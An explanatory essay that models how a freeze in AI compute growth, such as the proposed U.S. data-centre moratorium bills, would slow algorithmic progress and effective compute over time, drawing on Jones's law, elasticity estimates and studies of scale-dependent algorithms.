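# How the Timing of a Compute Growth Freeze Changes Its Effect on AI Progress

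## What would a freeze in compute growth stop?

A compute growth freeze stops growth in the computing power available to AI developers, who can keep using the chips they already have. Legislators and campaigners have proposed such freezes, usually as bans on building data centres, for reasons ranging from electricity bills to fear of losing control over AI. Models of AI progress suggest that a freeze would slow progress only a little at first and much more some years later, and that moving its start by two years can change the resulting delay by several years.

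"Compute" means computing power used for AI. Researchers measure the compute used for a single job, such as training one model, by counting the arithmetic operations it takes (floating-point operations, or FLOP). They measure the capacity of a company or a country by counting chips, converted to a standard type, usually Nvidia's H100. A newer chip with three times the H100's power counts as three H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

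### Where the compute goes

An AI developer uses its chips for experiments, training and inference. Experiments are trial runs in which researchers look for better algorithms and data. The final training run then produces the model that the company releases, and the compute used for this run is called training compute. Inference is running the released model to answer users.

Epoch AI found from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI later found that final runs were also a small share of R&D spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. These figures measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap between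 the two in operations performed is probably narrower. Even so, a freeze would affect the search for better methods at least as much as the size of the next model.

### How software and chips combine

Better methods do the same work as more chips. Software efficiency is the amount of capability that a unit of training compute buys, and its growth goes by the name of algorithmic progress. Multiplying the two gives effective compute, a common yardstick for how capable a model is:

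effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Effective compute is the product of training compute and training efficiency, so their annual growth factors multiply. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. It also estimates that better training techniques and data have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grows around fifteenfold a year.

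If a freeze holds training compute constant, effective compute still triples every year as long as algorithmic progress keeps its pace. Measured in doublings per year, that is about 40% of the former speed. But algorithmic progress comes partly from experiments, and a freeze also stops the growth of experiment compute. Much of the disagreement about what a freeze would achieve is about how far and how soon the threefold growth rate would fall.

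Effective compute is a simplified measure that leaves out the compute a model uses while working on an answer. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes particularly large gains from this use of compute in mathematics, software engineering and science. A freeze would also limit these gains, since a chip that spends longer on one user's question is unavailable to other users during that time.

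### Stock and flow

A stock is an amount accumulated so far, and a flow is the rate at which something adds to it. A library's books are a stock, and its yearly purchases are a flow. If the library stops buying books, readers can still borrow everything it already has, so nobody notices a difference on the first day. But they miss out on the books it would have bought, and the number of those grows every year. If the library only stops raising its budget, its collection keeps growing.

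The world's working AI chips are a stock, and the chips that companies add each quarter are a flow. Freezing the budget for chips is different from freezing the stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that flat spending on chips could still enlarge the stock for years.

Both quantities are growing fast, but more slowly than before. The flow, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI attributes that earlier surge to the rush for capacity after the first ChatGPT and GPT-4, led by Nvidia's then-new H100. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter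 that ended in July 2026.

The total stock of compute capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to Epoch AI's data up to January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 gives the most recent annual figure as 2.6-fold. The two estimates measure slightly different things, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to the slowdown.

Because compute capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, more than 60% of the capacity in place at the end of a year was added during that year. If a freeze began in January and the trend would otherwise have held, developers would end that year with under 40% of the compute they would have had, and the next year with about 15%. A freeze would take away less if growth were going to slow anyway, which may well happen. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that its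 rapid growth will continue past 2026.

### Four measures that people call a pause

The word "pause" covers at least four measures, and they act on different things.

| Measure | Chips already running | New chips | Final training runs | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth freeze | Keep running | No net additions | Can grow only at the expense of other uses | Continue within a fixed total |
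| Compute cut | Some go dark | No net additions | Less compute to draw on | Less compute to draw on |
| Ban on larger training runs | Keep running | Allowed | Limited in size | Continue, on growing compute |
| Halt to all AI research | Can still serve users | Allowed | Stop | Stop |

A compute cut reduces the compute developers already have, so it affects them immediately. A freeze only stops that amount from growing, so it is the least disruptive of the four at first.

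The best-known call for a pause, the March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This would have banned larger training runs, but a laboratory could have complied while it kept buying chips and testing algorithms at GPT-4's scale or below. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others have since called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at every cognitive task. This comes nearer to a halt in research, but only research towards one kind of system. Other proposals would cap only the compute used for research.

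### The data centre moratorium

Both appeals appear in the findings of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced on 25 March 2026. The bill itself proposes a different kind of measure from the appeals. It would stop data center construction but would not limit training runs or research.

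From the day the bill became law, work to build or upgrade an AI data centre "may not commence or proceed", which would halt work on half-finished sites and block planned ones. The ban would cover any site where companies develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. OpenAI alone had access to about 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025.

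The moratorium would have no fixed end date. It would last until Congress had passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, giving workers a share of the economic gains, and setting conditions for any later data centres. Those conditions would protect against higher electricity bills and environmental harm, let local communities refuse a data centre, bar government subsidies and require union jobs. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Because Congress would have to agree on so much, such a moratorium could last for years.

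Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez leads the U.S. House's companion bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which dates from June. Neither bill has become law, but their prospects have improved since Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Two weeks later, a group of sitting and incoming House members urged passage, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has called for a moratorium of his own. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) quotes an economist who thought a nationwide halt "blunt and economically costly" and would rather make developers pay for the power they use. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres, could veto any such bill.

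Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders went beyond the moratorium in a Senate speech on 1 December, calling for laws to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that he will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January. Those measures would affect research differently from the moratorium.

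### What the moratorium would leave alone

Every chip in a finished data centre could go on running, on whatever work its owner chose.

The moratorium's effect on chips already on order is harder to determine. The U.S. Senate bill doesn't limit making or buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were in operation, because installation takes a quarter or two. Installing the rest would have raised working compute by between 25% and 67% with no further sales. Under the moratorium, some of those chips could still go into empty racks in finished buildings. How many would depend on whether filling a rack counts as "upgrading", another term the bill doesn't define. Chips meant for unfinished sites, which take a year or more to build, would have to be installed elsewhere.

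Some might go abroad, but Sanders's bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work of any kind, to every country without comparable laws. Since "comparable" refers to that same long list of subjects, the ban would probably cover most of the world. Chips already there would keep running, and the ban would do little about countries that make their own, most obviously China. China has far less AI compute than the United States, but its data centres could keep growing after American ones stopped.

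A freeze would fix total compute but still let any one use or company take a larger share of it, and this may be its largest gap. Based on mid-2025 spending, Epoch AI judged that leading labs might keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years just by using more of their existing chips for training. They have probably made part of that shift since then.

During a freeze, the richest developers could also gain compute by outbidding other users for existing capacity, at rising prices. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20%. The rest runs recommendation feeds, image generators, smaller firms' models and the like. Developers already trade capacity on a large scale. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent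 all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by its competitor xAI. The moratorium would therefore come close to freezing American compute, and its export rule would go some way towards a worldwide freeze, but a single leading laboratory's compute might keep growing for a year or two.

Suppose, though, that none of these gaps existed and that the world's compute stopped growing overnight, with every company's share fixed. Each developer would still have the same chips, staff and knowledge of how to train models. Work already under way would continue, including experiments that produce better algorithms, and developers could use those algorithms to train better models on the same chips. They would lose only the work that future chips would have done. How much does AI progress depend on that work, and how long would it take for anyone to notice its absence?

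## Why does a freeze do little at first and more later?

For software, a first answer comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain how research raises the productivity of whole economies. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software in general, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. If we know how fast research effort was growing before a freeze, and how much of that growth would continue after it, we can use the equation to calculate how much algorithmic progress would slow in each later year.

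### Jones's law

The equation relates the growth of software efficiency, A, to research effort, R. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the growth of A with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026 a developer could match its performance in basic training with about one seven-hundredth of the effort, so by that measure A had risen 700-fold. Research effort is the combined input of experiment compute and labour. Jones's law is then:

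g = θ × R × A^(−β)

Here g is the continuously compounded growth rate of A, and θ is a constant that depends on the units. If software efficiency triples in a year, g is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of three.

Doubling research effort doubles g. The last term lowers g as software gets better, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and each further percentage improvement takes more research. The number β measures how steeply the difficulty rises. If β is 1, doubling software efficiency halves the growth that a given research effort produces. Jones also raised research effort to a power, λ, because twice as many people working at the same time don't necessarily find twice as much. To keep the algebra short, R here means research effort after that adjustment.

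Estimates of β differ widely between fields. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) uses values of two or three for the American economy as a whole. Epoch AI's best data on software come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test every proposed change. Doubling the research effort on Stockfish eventually produced about 0.83 of a doubling in efficiency, which would put β near 1.2 if λ is 1.

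The effect of a freeze, though, depends most on whether β is above zero. According to Cunningham and colleagues, when research effort stays fixed, software growth gradually fades if β is positive, continues at the same percentage rate forever if β is zero, and speeds up by itself if β is negative. So if β is zero, a freeze would leave algorithmic progress at its current speed indefinitely.

There is fairly good reason to think β is positive. If β were zero, g would rise in step with research effort, which has been growing exponentially for years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tracks the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the length of software tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. Time horizons grew at a steady exponential rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did OpenAI's R&D compute. Developers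 were putting in far more research each year and getting about the same percentage improvement. This evidence is indirect, because time horizons depend on training compute as well as software, but it is what one would expect if ideas were getting harder to find.

### Progress as a stock of past research

Jones's law, a rule about how hard the next idea is to find, can be rearranged into a rule about how much research people have already done.

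When A rises by 1%, A^β rises by about β per cent. Multiplying both sides of the law by β and by A^β therefore gives:

yearly change in A^β = β × θ × R

The right-hand side no longer contains A. A unit of research effort adds the same amount to A^β whether it took place in 2015 or 2025. If K is the total of all research effort so far, then, counting from a time when there was hardly any software to speak of:

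A^β = β × θ × K

K is a knowledge stock that research effort adds to over time. Software efficiency is proportional to K if β is 1, and to the square root of K if β is 2. In the second case, developers need four times as much accumulated research to double efficiency.

Experiments in this stock never lose value, and they count as soon as they happen. Real research becomes outdated and takes time to reach a released model, so including depreciation and delay would change when a freeze has its effect.

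Putting the new expression for A^β back into Jones's law makes θ drop out:

g = (1/β) × (R/K)

The speed of algorithmic progress depends on the ratio of current research to all past research. To sustain the same percentage growth, developers must add to the stock of research in proportion to its size, so as the stock grows, they need more research each year. Similarly, a library with a fixed budget buys the same number of books every year, but they make up a shrinking share of its collection.

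### How much work the stock contains

Suppose research effort has grown at a steady rate, r, for a long time. Most of the research ever done is then recent, and the total comes to K = R/r. Dividing R by K gives r, so:

g = r/β

Software efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate proportional to the growth rate of research effort, regardless of how large that effort is. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) puts the growth of U.S. research at 4.2% a year and the resulting productivity growth at 1.61%, or about 0.38 percentage points of productivity growth for each point of research growth.

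Since K = R/r, the stock of all past research equals 1/r years of research at the current pace. For the American economy, with research growing 4.2% a year, that is about 24 years. AI research effort has grown much faster, so its stock is plausibly only about two years.

A freeze could affect AI within a few years, while the same event in the wider economy would take decades to show. Rapid growth leaves a field with little accumulated work compared with what it does each year, so its progress depends heavily on that growth continuing. If research effort across the American economy stopped growing tomorrow, researchers would need 24 years to double their accumulated work, at which point the growth it supports would have fallen by half. In AI, the same doubling would take about two years.

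### The day growth stops

In the simplest case, research effort stays fixed at its level on the day of the freeze. On that day R and K are both unchanged, so g is unchanged too.

From then on, K goes on rising while R stays flat. At the start K is worth 1/r years of work, and each year of the freeze adds one more. After t years it is worth 1/r + t years, and the speed of progress has fallen from its original value, g0, to:

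g = g0/(1 + rt)

After 1/r years, the stock has doubled and the speed has halved. Halving the speed again takes another 2/r years, because the stock must double again while growing by the same amount each year. Progress therefore slows most sharply at the start and more gradually later, but it never stops completely.

Jones derives the same path from a model in which the population, and with it the number of people who have ideas, shrinks forever. Technology in this model approaches a ceiling. As the rate of shrinkage in his solution approaches zero, the ceiling rises without limit and the solution becomes the formula for a freeze. A constant population still makes endless progress, in his words "at a rate that slows over time". Similarly, software would improve without limit under a permanent freeze, but would eventually level off if research shrank steadily forever.

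The speed starts falling at once, so it may seem odd that a freeze does little at first. But what people notice is how good the software is, and that depends on all the speed lost so far. The loss of speed begins at zero and grows roughly in proportion to time. The lost progress is the sum of those losses, so it grows with the square of time. In the early part of a freeze, the shortfall in the logarithm of A is about:

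g0 × r × t²/2

Doubling the length of a freeze roughly quadruples the software progress lost. In the first weeks, the loss would be far too small to detect.

β is missing from both the ratio g/g0 and the time it takes to halve. Two people can disagree about how fast ideas get harder to find and still agree on how quickly a freeze would bite, as long as they agree on r. They do have to assume that research effort grew steadily before the freeze. If it had surged in the last few years, the stock would be worth fewer years of current work, and progress would slow down faster.

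American corn is an example of progress under flat research effort. Spending on agricultural research in the United States stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, according to a book from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Over that period, corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. That annual gain was 1.5% of the yield at the start and 1.0% at the end. Jones's law gives this straight-line growth when research effort is constant and β is 1.

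Economists disagree about the corn figures. Some see falling percentage growth from constant effort as proof that ideas get harder to find. Others answer that farmers gained as many bushels in the last year as in the first, so nothing got harder. For AI the percentages matter more, because capability tends to follow the number of times effective compute has doubled. If effective compute grew in a straight line, as corn did, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

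### When labour keeps growing

A compute growth freeze wouldn't hold all research effort constant. Developers could still hire people, and more of the work could pass to AI systems that run on existing chips. Suppose that a share s of the former growth in research effort survives, so that effort now grows at the rate s × r. The stock after t years is then the old stock plus everything that this slowly rising effort has added. Dividing the new R by the new K gives:

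g/g0 = s/(1 − (1 − s) × e^(−srt))

At the start of the freeze, the exponential term and the whole expression both equal 1, so progress again continues at full speed. Over many years the exponential term approaches zero, so g/g0 approaches s. If 30% of the growth in research effort survives, algorithmic progress eventually settles at 30% of its former speed, whereas with no surviving growth it would keep slowing towards zero.

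An example needs values for r and s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding at an AI company. The following inputs are close to that model's, simplified so that the sum fits on paper:

- Ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold. Experiment compute grows two- to threefold a year, which raises research effort by a factor of about 1.4.
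- A hundred times as much labour raises research effort about threefold. Labour grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, which raises research effort by about 1.15.

Growth in labour and experiment compute together multiplies research effort by 1.61 each year, so r is the natural logarithm of 1.61, or 0.476. Labour contributes 0.14 of that, or about 30%, so s is 0.3 if a freeze ends all growth in experiment compute and does not affect labour growth.

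These are rough judgements, partly based on asking researchers. The example is an illustration, not a forecast, and it leaves out any speed-up from AI systems that take over research.

| Years after the freeze | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with before | Progress made so far, in years at the old speed | Years behind | Speed if labour stopped growing too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
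| 1 | 76% | 0.87 | 0.13 | 68% |
| 2 | 63% | 1.56 | 0.44 | 51% |
| 5 | 46% | 3.15 | 1.85 | 30% |
| 12 | 34% | 5.85 | 6.15 | 15% |

After one year, software is about seven weeks behind where it would have been without the freeze. That delay is within the normal variation between model releases, so an observer could easily conclude that the freeze had failed. The gap grows to five months after two years, nearly two years after five, and more than six years after twelve. Over the twelve years, algorithmic progress averages about 49% of its old speed. The fast early years raise that average, and for most of the period progress is well below 50% of its old speed.

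This slowdown is measured against the speed before the freeze, so if research effort was going to grow more slowly anyway, the freeze would cause less of the slowdown.

A simpler method, which leaves out the transition, implies that a freeze would stop AI progress on the first day. Whitfill and colleagues use Jones's law with experiment compute as the only input, and assume that growth has already settled at its long-run rate. Progress is then proportional to the growth of compute, so if compute stops growing, progress stops too. They don't use the rule this way, and they state that it holds only after an adjustment period, which they estimate at months while compute is growing very fast.

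The length of that adjustment depends on how fast research effort is growing. Once growth is near its new long-run rate, the remaining gap halves in about the time that research effort takes to double. In the example, effort doubles every 18 months before the freeze and takes almost five years to double afterwards. If effort stopped growing, it would never double. The shortcut is reasonable for a moderate slowdown in compute, but it fails for a freeze because the transition could last longer than the period of interest.

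### A shock to the flow

The chain from chips to software contains two stocks, working compute and knowledge. Working compute and researchers together produce research each year, which adds to the stock of knowledge.

A freeze stops the flow of new chips, so the amount of research done each year stays level instead of rising. That research still adds to the knowledge stock, which keeps growing. The experiments prevented by the freeze take time to add up to much compared with the work researchers have already done.

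A compute cut immediately lowers the yearly flow of research. With the example's inputs, removing 90% of experiment compute would reduce research effort by a factor of 2.5. K would not have changed yet, so algorithmic progress would fall to 40% of its former speed on the same day. The freeze in the example takes about seven years to slow progress that much.

Even a cut in compute would not reduce the stock of knowledge. Developers who lost most of their chips would keep their existing models and still know as much about training models as they did the day before. The stock would shrink only if researchers forgot what they know. Under Jones's law, software efficiency would then drop immediately but grow faster than before, because the same research effort would be a larger fraction of a smaller K.

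### Training compute stops sooner

Effective compute has two factors, software efficiency and training compute. Past research can keep software efficiency growing for a while after a freeze begins, but it can't do the same for training compute. If every use of chips kept its share of a fixed total, the compute available for the largest training runs would stop growing on the first day of the freeze.

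Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so one month into a freeze it would have been 14% higher without the freeze. Software efficiency would have been only about 0.1% higher. The loss of training compute, counted in doublings, grows at a steady rate from the start, while the loss of software progress grows very slowly at first and then faster.

If we apply Epoch AI's estimate that software efficiency triples every year to the example, effective compute would grow about 2.6-fold in the first year of the freeze instead of fifteenfold. Its growth rate, measured in doublings per year, would start at 40% of the old rate, which is what steady algorithmic progress alone would give, and fall to 31% after one year and 19% after five as that progress slowed. A freeze therefore does little at first to software or to the models people can already use, but it has a much larger early effect on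 the growth of effective compute.

Developers could soften the first drop by moving chips into training, but they would lose revenue if those chips came from serving users. If the chips came from experiments, research effort would fall below its level on the day of the freeze, so algorithmic progress would slow sooner than in the table. A developer would then have a better model this year but worse algorithms in later years.

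The freeze's effect in later years depends most on s. If labour supplied 70% of the growth in research effort instead of 30%, algorithmic progress would still run at 89% of its pre-freeze speed after one year and 74% after five, and it would never fall below 70%. A freeze would then slow AI progress mostly by limiting training compute, and would do little to slow algorithmic progress.

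## How much does algorithmic progress depend on growing compute?

Counted in doublings, better algorithms and data account for roughly 40% of past progress. They would not necessarily keep delivering that much if compute stopped growing, because researchers found those algorithms by running experiments on a fast-growing supply of chips. Both factors grew during the period measured, so we can't infer from the split what either would have contributed without the other.

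Some people who expect a halt to achieve little argue that researchers find better algorithms through many small runs, and usually know how a method will perform before they try it at full size. This is a good argument against relying on a ban on large training runs, but a weaker one against a freeze, which also limits how many small runs developers can do.

More historical data wouldn't show how much algorithmic progress depends on compute rather than researchers, because the two grew together. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and experiment compute at leading developers both grew about threefold a year. At equal growth rates, a formula that attributes all progress to compute fits the record as well as one that attributes it all to researchers. Whitfill and colleagues include only compute in their main model, but they show in an appendix that adding researchers would leave their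 equation unchanged as long as hiring slowed whenever compute growth did. In a freeze, hiring could continue without new chips, so predictions would depend heavily on the weight given to each input.

That weight is an elasticity, the percentage by which research effort changes when experiment compute changes by 1% and labour stays the same. If it were zero, a freeze would limit the size of training runs but not affect the search for better algorithms. If it were one, research effort would change in proportion to experiment compute.

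### Researchers' guesses and companies' budgets

Drawing on interviews and surveys of researchers, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the experiment compute gives 2.5 times the research effort. This corresponds to an elasticity of 0.4 (log 2.5 / log 10). A separate estimate, that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress about twofold, implies an elasticity of 0.43.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since both numbers are judgements. The AI Futures Project says only some of its model's inputs are grounded in data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Anyone answering such a question may also overlook how a team would change its research plan after a year of scarcity, because it is easier to picture this year's plan with most of the chips missing. The project's model similarly doesn't let developers shift towards research that needs less compute. Both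 omissions probably make the estimated elasticity too high for a long freeze.

Companies' actual spending offers another check. A company that spends its research budget well will shift money between salaries and chips until an extra dollar buys the same amount of progress from either. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, provided that doubling every input doubles research effort. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of developing a model. That leaves up to two-thirds for compute, which implies an elasticity of as much as 0.67.

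This figure and the 0.4 are on different scales, so they don't conflict. In the budget calculation, the elasticities of compute and labour must add up to one. In the AI Futures Project's model they add up to less, because doubling both inputs less than doubles research effort. Compute's elasticity in that model is 0.4, and labour's is 0.24, since a hundred times the labour gives about three times the effort. Compute makes up 63% of the two elasticities' total, which is close to what the budgets imply.

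The budget figure has its own weaknesses. It dates from 2024, it combines final training runs with experiments, and developers now also spend billions of dollars on data. If companies misjudge what their chips are worth, their spending shows only what they believe, although they back those beliefs with a lot of money.

Neither method shows whether the elasticity would stay the same during a freeze. As compute becomes scarcer relative to staff, it will matter less if extra researchers can easily replace missing chips, and more if they can't. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. They found that labour replaced compute easily when they counted all research compute, but poorly when they measured compute by how many experiments near the size of the largest models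 it could run. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

By the second way of counting, developers have probably been able to run fewer near-frontier experiments each year, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. If a freeze also stopped the largest runs from growing, that decline would end. Developers would lose the chance to explore new sizes, but they could run as many experiments at the existing frontier as before.

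Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer could test directly how much algorithmic progress depends on compute by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper version, in which managers estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

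### Algorithms that need scale

Growing compute may also contribute to algorithmic progress without any new experiments, because some methods save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs. Developers who adopt one of these methods keep gaining from it as long as their compute grows. Other methods are scale-independent, meaning they save the same proportion in a run of any size, for example by always reaching the same result with a third of the compute.

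Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much of past algorithmic progress was scale-dependent. They trained small language models of two designs and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. One was the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and was a leading design until 2017. The other was the Transformer, which replaced it and is used in nearly all of today's language models.

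The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's errors fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew. The researchers then extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and combined them with other estimates.

| Change between 2012 and 2023 | Saving in compute at 2023 scale |
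|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements covered | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

Kaplan and Chinchilla are rules for dividing a training budget between model size and training data. The Kaplan rule, from 2020, put most of any increase into model size. The Chinchilla rule, from 2022, increases both in equal proportion, and it saves more compute relative to the Kaplan rule as budgets grow. This row comes from published formulas and assumes that developers followed each rule in turn.

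Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total, counted in doublings. Refinements to the Transformer since 2017 gave small gains that were about equal at every size tested. The team also measured several changes one at a time, and multiplying those savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but making all the changes at once gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

The most useful comparison for a freeze is with a developer who never scaled up. At 10^16 operations, all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 amounts to only about a 20-fold gain, or 4.3 doublings, compared with 11.7 doublings at the scale of 2023. A developer who stayed at the smaller scale would have seen little more than a third as many doublings, even with access to everything that better-equipped laboratories invented.

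A second calculation gives a similar share. If a Transformer design never changes but is trained with 4.1 times as much compute each year, which is the historical trend, its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total rate of progress since 2012 at 2.1-fold a year against the LSTM, so scaling up an unchanged design could account for about two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

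Algorithmic progress that depends on scaling compute would stop on the first day of a freeze. Past research couldn't keep it going, because that research is already finished and only the compute is missing. If two-thirds of the threefold yearly gain in software efficiency came from scaling, effective compute would grow at about 15% of its former rate at the start of the freeze, rather than the 40% expected if algorithmic progress continued steadily.

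That is probably too pessimistic. The largest LSTM in the experiments used around 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figures extend the trend about 100,000-fold. Epoch AI objected to an extrapolation of that length in an earlier version of the paper. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The evidence that the gap widens is stronger, since the widening appears within the sizes they tested.

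A bigger doubt is whether anything like the move from LSTM to Transformer is still happening. Whitfill and colleagues compared two families of recent models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods with very different amounts of compute. The length of task the models could handle rose with compute at about the same rate in both families, over roughly four orders of magnitude. Both families are modern Transformers, so the comparison was unlikely to show a difference as large as the one between LSTMs and Transformers. But the result fits the finding that refinements since 2017 have hardly changed the slope.

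Much recent progress may also come from better data, which the MIT experiments left out. Epoch AI points to developers' heavy spending on data and to improved filtering and synthetic text (text written by other models). In early 2026 it also observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent algorithms. Its best guess for all progress in software is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The 2.1-fold rate would account for only about a third of that on a log scale. But better data also depends partly on compute, because synthetic text often comes from a larger model that someone had to train first, so a freeze would eventually limit this source of progress too.

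Other evidence points towards more dependence on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, as a constant twofold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that found savings of 7-fold and 20-fold, both growing with compute. It also argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, works badly on small models because they rarely succeed. No one has measured how the benefit of reinforcement learning changes with model size as cleanly as for the Transformer.

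Scale also affects what researchers discover. A method that helps only in large runs can look useless in a small test, and one that looks promising in a small test can fail in a large run. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that failed this way. During a freeze, developers would find it harder to spot an advance like the Transformer if it needed more compute than they had. On the other hand, Forethought notes that each increase in compute opens up a new set of possible algorithms, which researchers then explore. Training runs have grown so quickly that there are probably many methods suited to today's sizes left to find, and a freeze would give developers time to look for them.

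### A model in which capability stalls

The appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper takes dependence on scale to its limit. Instead of simply multiplying software efficiency, A, by training compute, T, to measure capability, C, it uses:

C = min(A, T) × T

Under the new formula, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T both equal 10, so capability C is 100. If researchers then raise A to 1,000 while compute stays frozen, the usual formula gives a capability of 10,000, but the new one still gives 100. Further improvements to algorithms would leave capability at T² until someone built more chips.

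Cunningham and colleagues offer this as an extreme case and don't estimate how close it is to reality. The 20-fold gain at 10^16 operations rules out the literal version, in which a developer with fixed compute would eventually gain nothing.

They also argue that the past may exaggerate the problem. Developers have spent a decade expecting more compute every year, so they had much more reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale than for ones that make the most of a fixed budget. A long freeze would reverse those incentives. Academic laboratories already do some work on fixed-budget algorithms because they can't afford large runs.

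How strong this reply is depends on whether good algorithms for fixed compute budgets exist but have been neglected. Epoch AI suspects that they are hard to find, or researchers would have found more of them already. This seems fair for large gains. Any method that cut the cost of training tenfold at today's scale would be worth a fortune even to a company that was also buying more chips, so developers have had good reason to look. Redirecting research toward such algorithms would therefore soften a freeze, but it would take time and is unlikely to make up for everything that scaling used to provide.

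### What past innovations cost

If new algorithms require huge experiments, the experiments behind existing ones should have been huge too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers described their methods in detail. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and the computing power of the hardware that ran them.

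Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The team that introduced the Transformer used eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations to develop, often because they did the same calculations more efficiently, which could be shown without a full training run. Some of these nine still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

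Barnett then found that a cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would capping total operations at the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Taken at face value, this implies a tiny elasticity. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, so a limit of eight would have cut its compute more than ten-thousandfold. If that only halved the number of innovations, the elasticity would be about 0.07.

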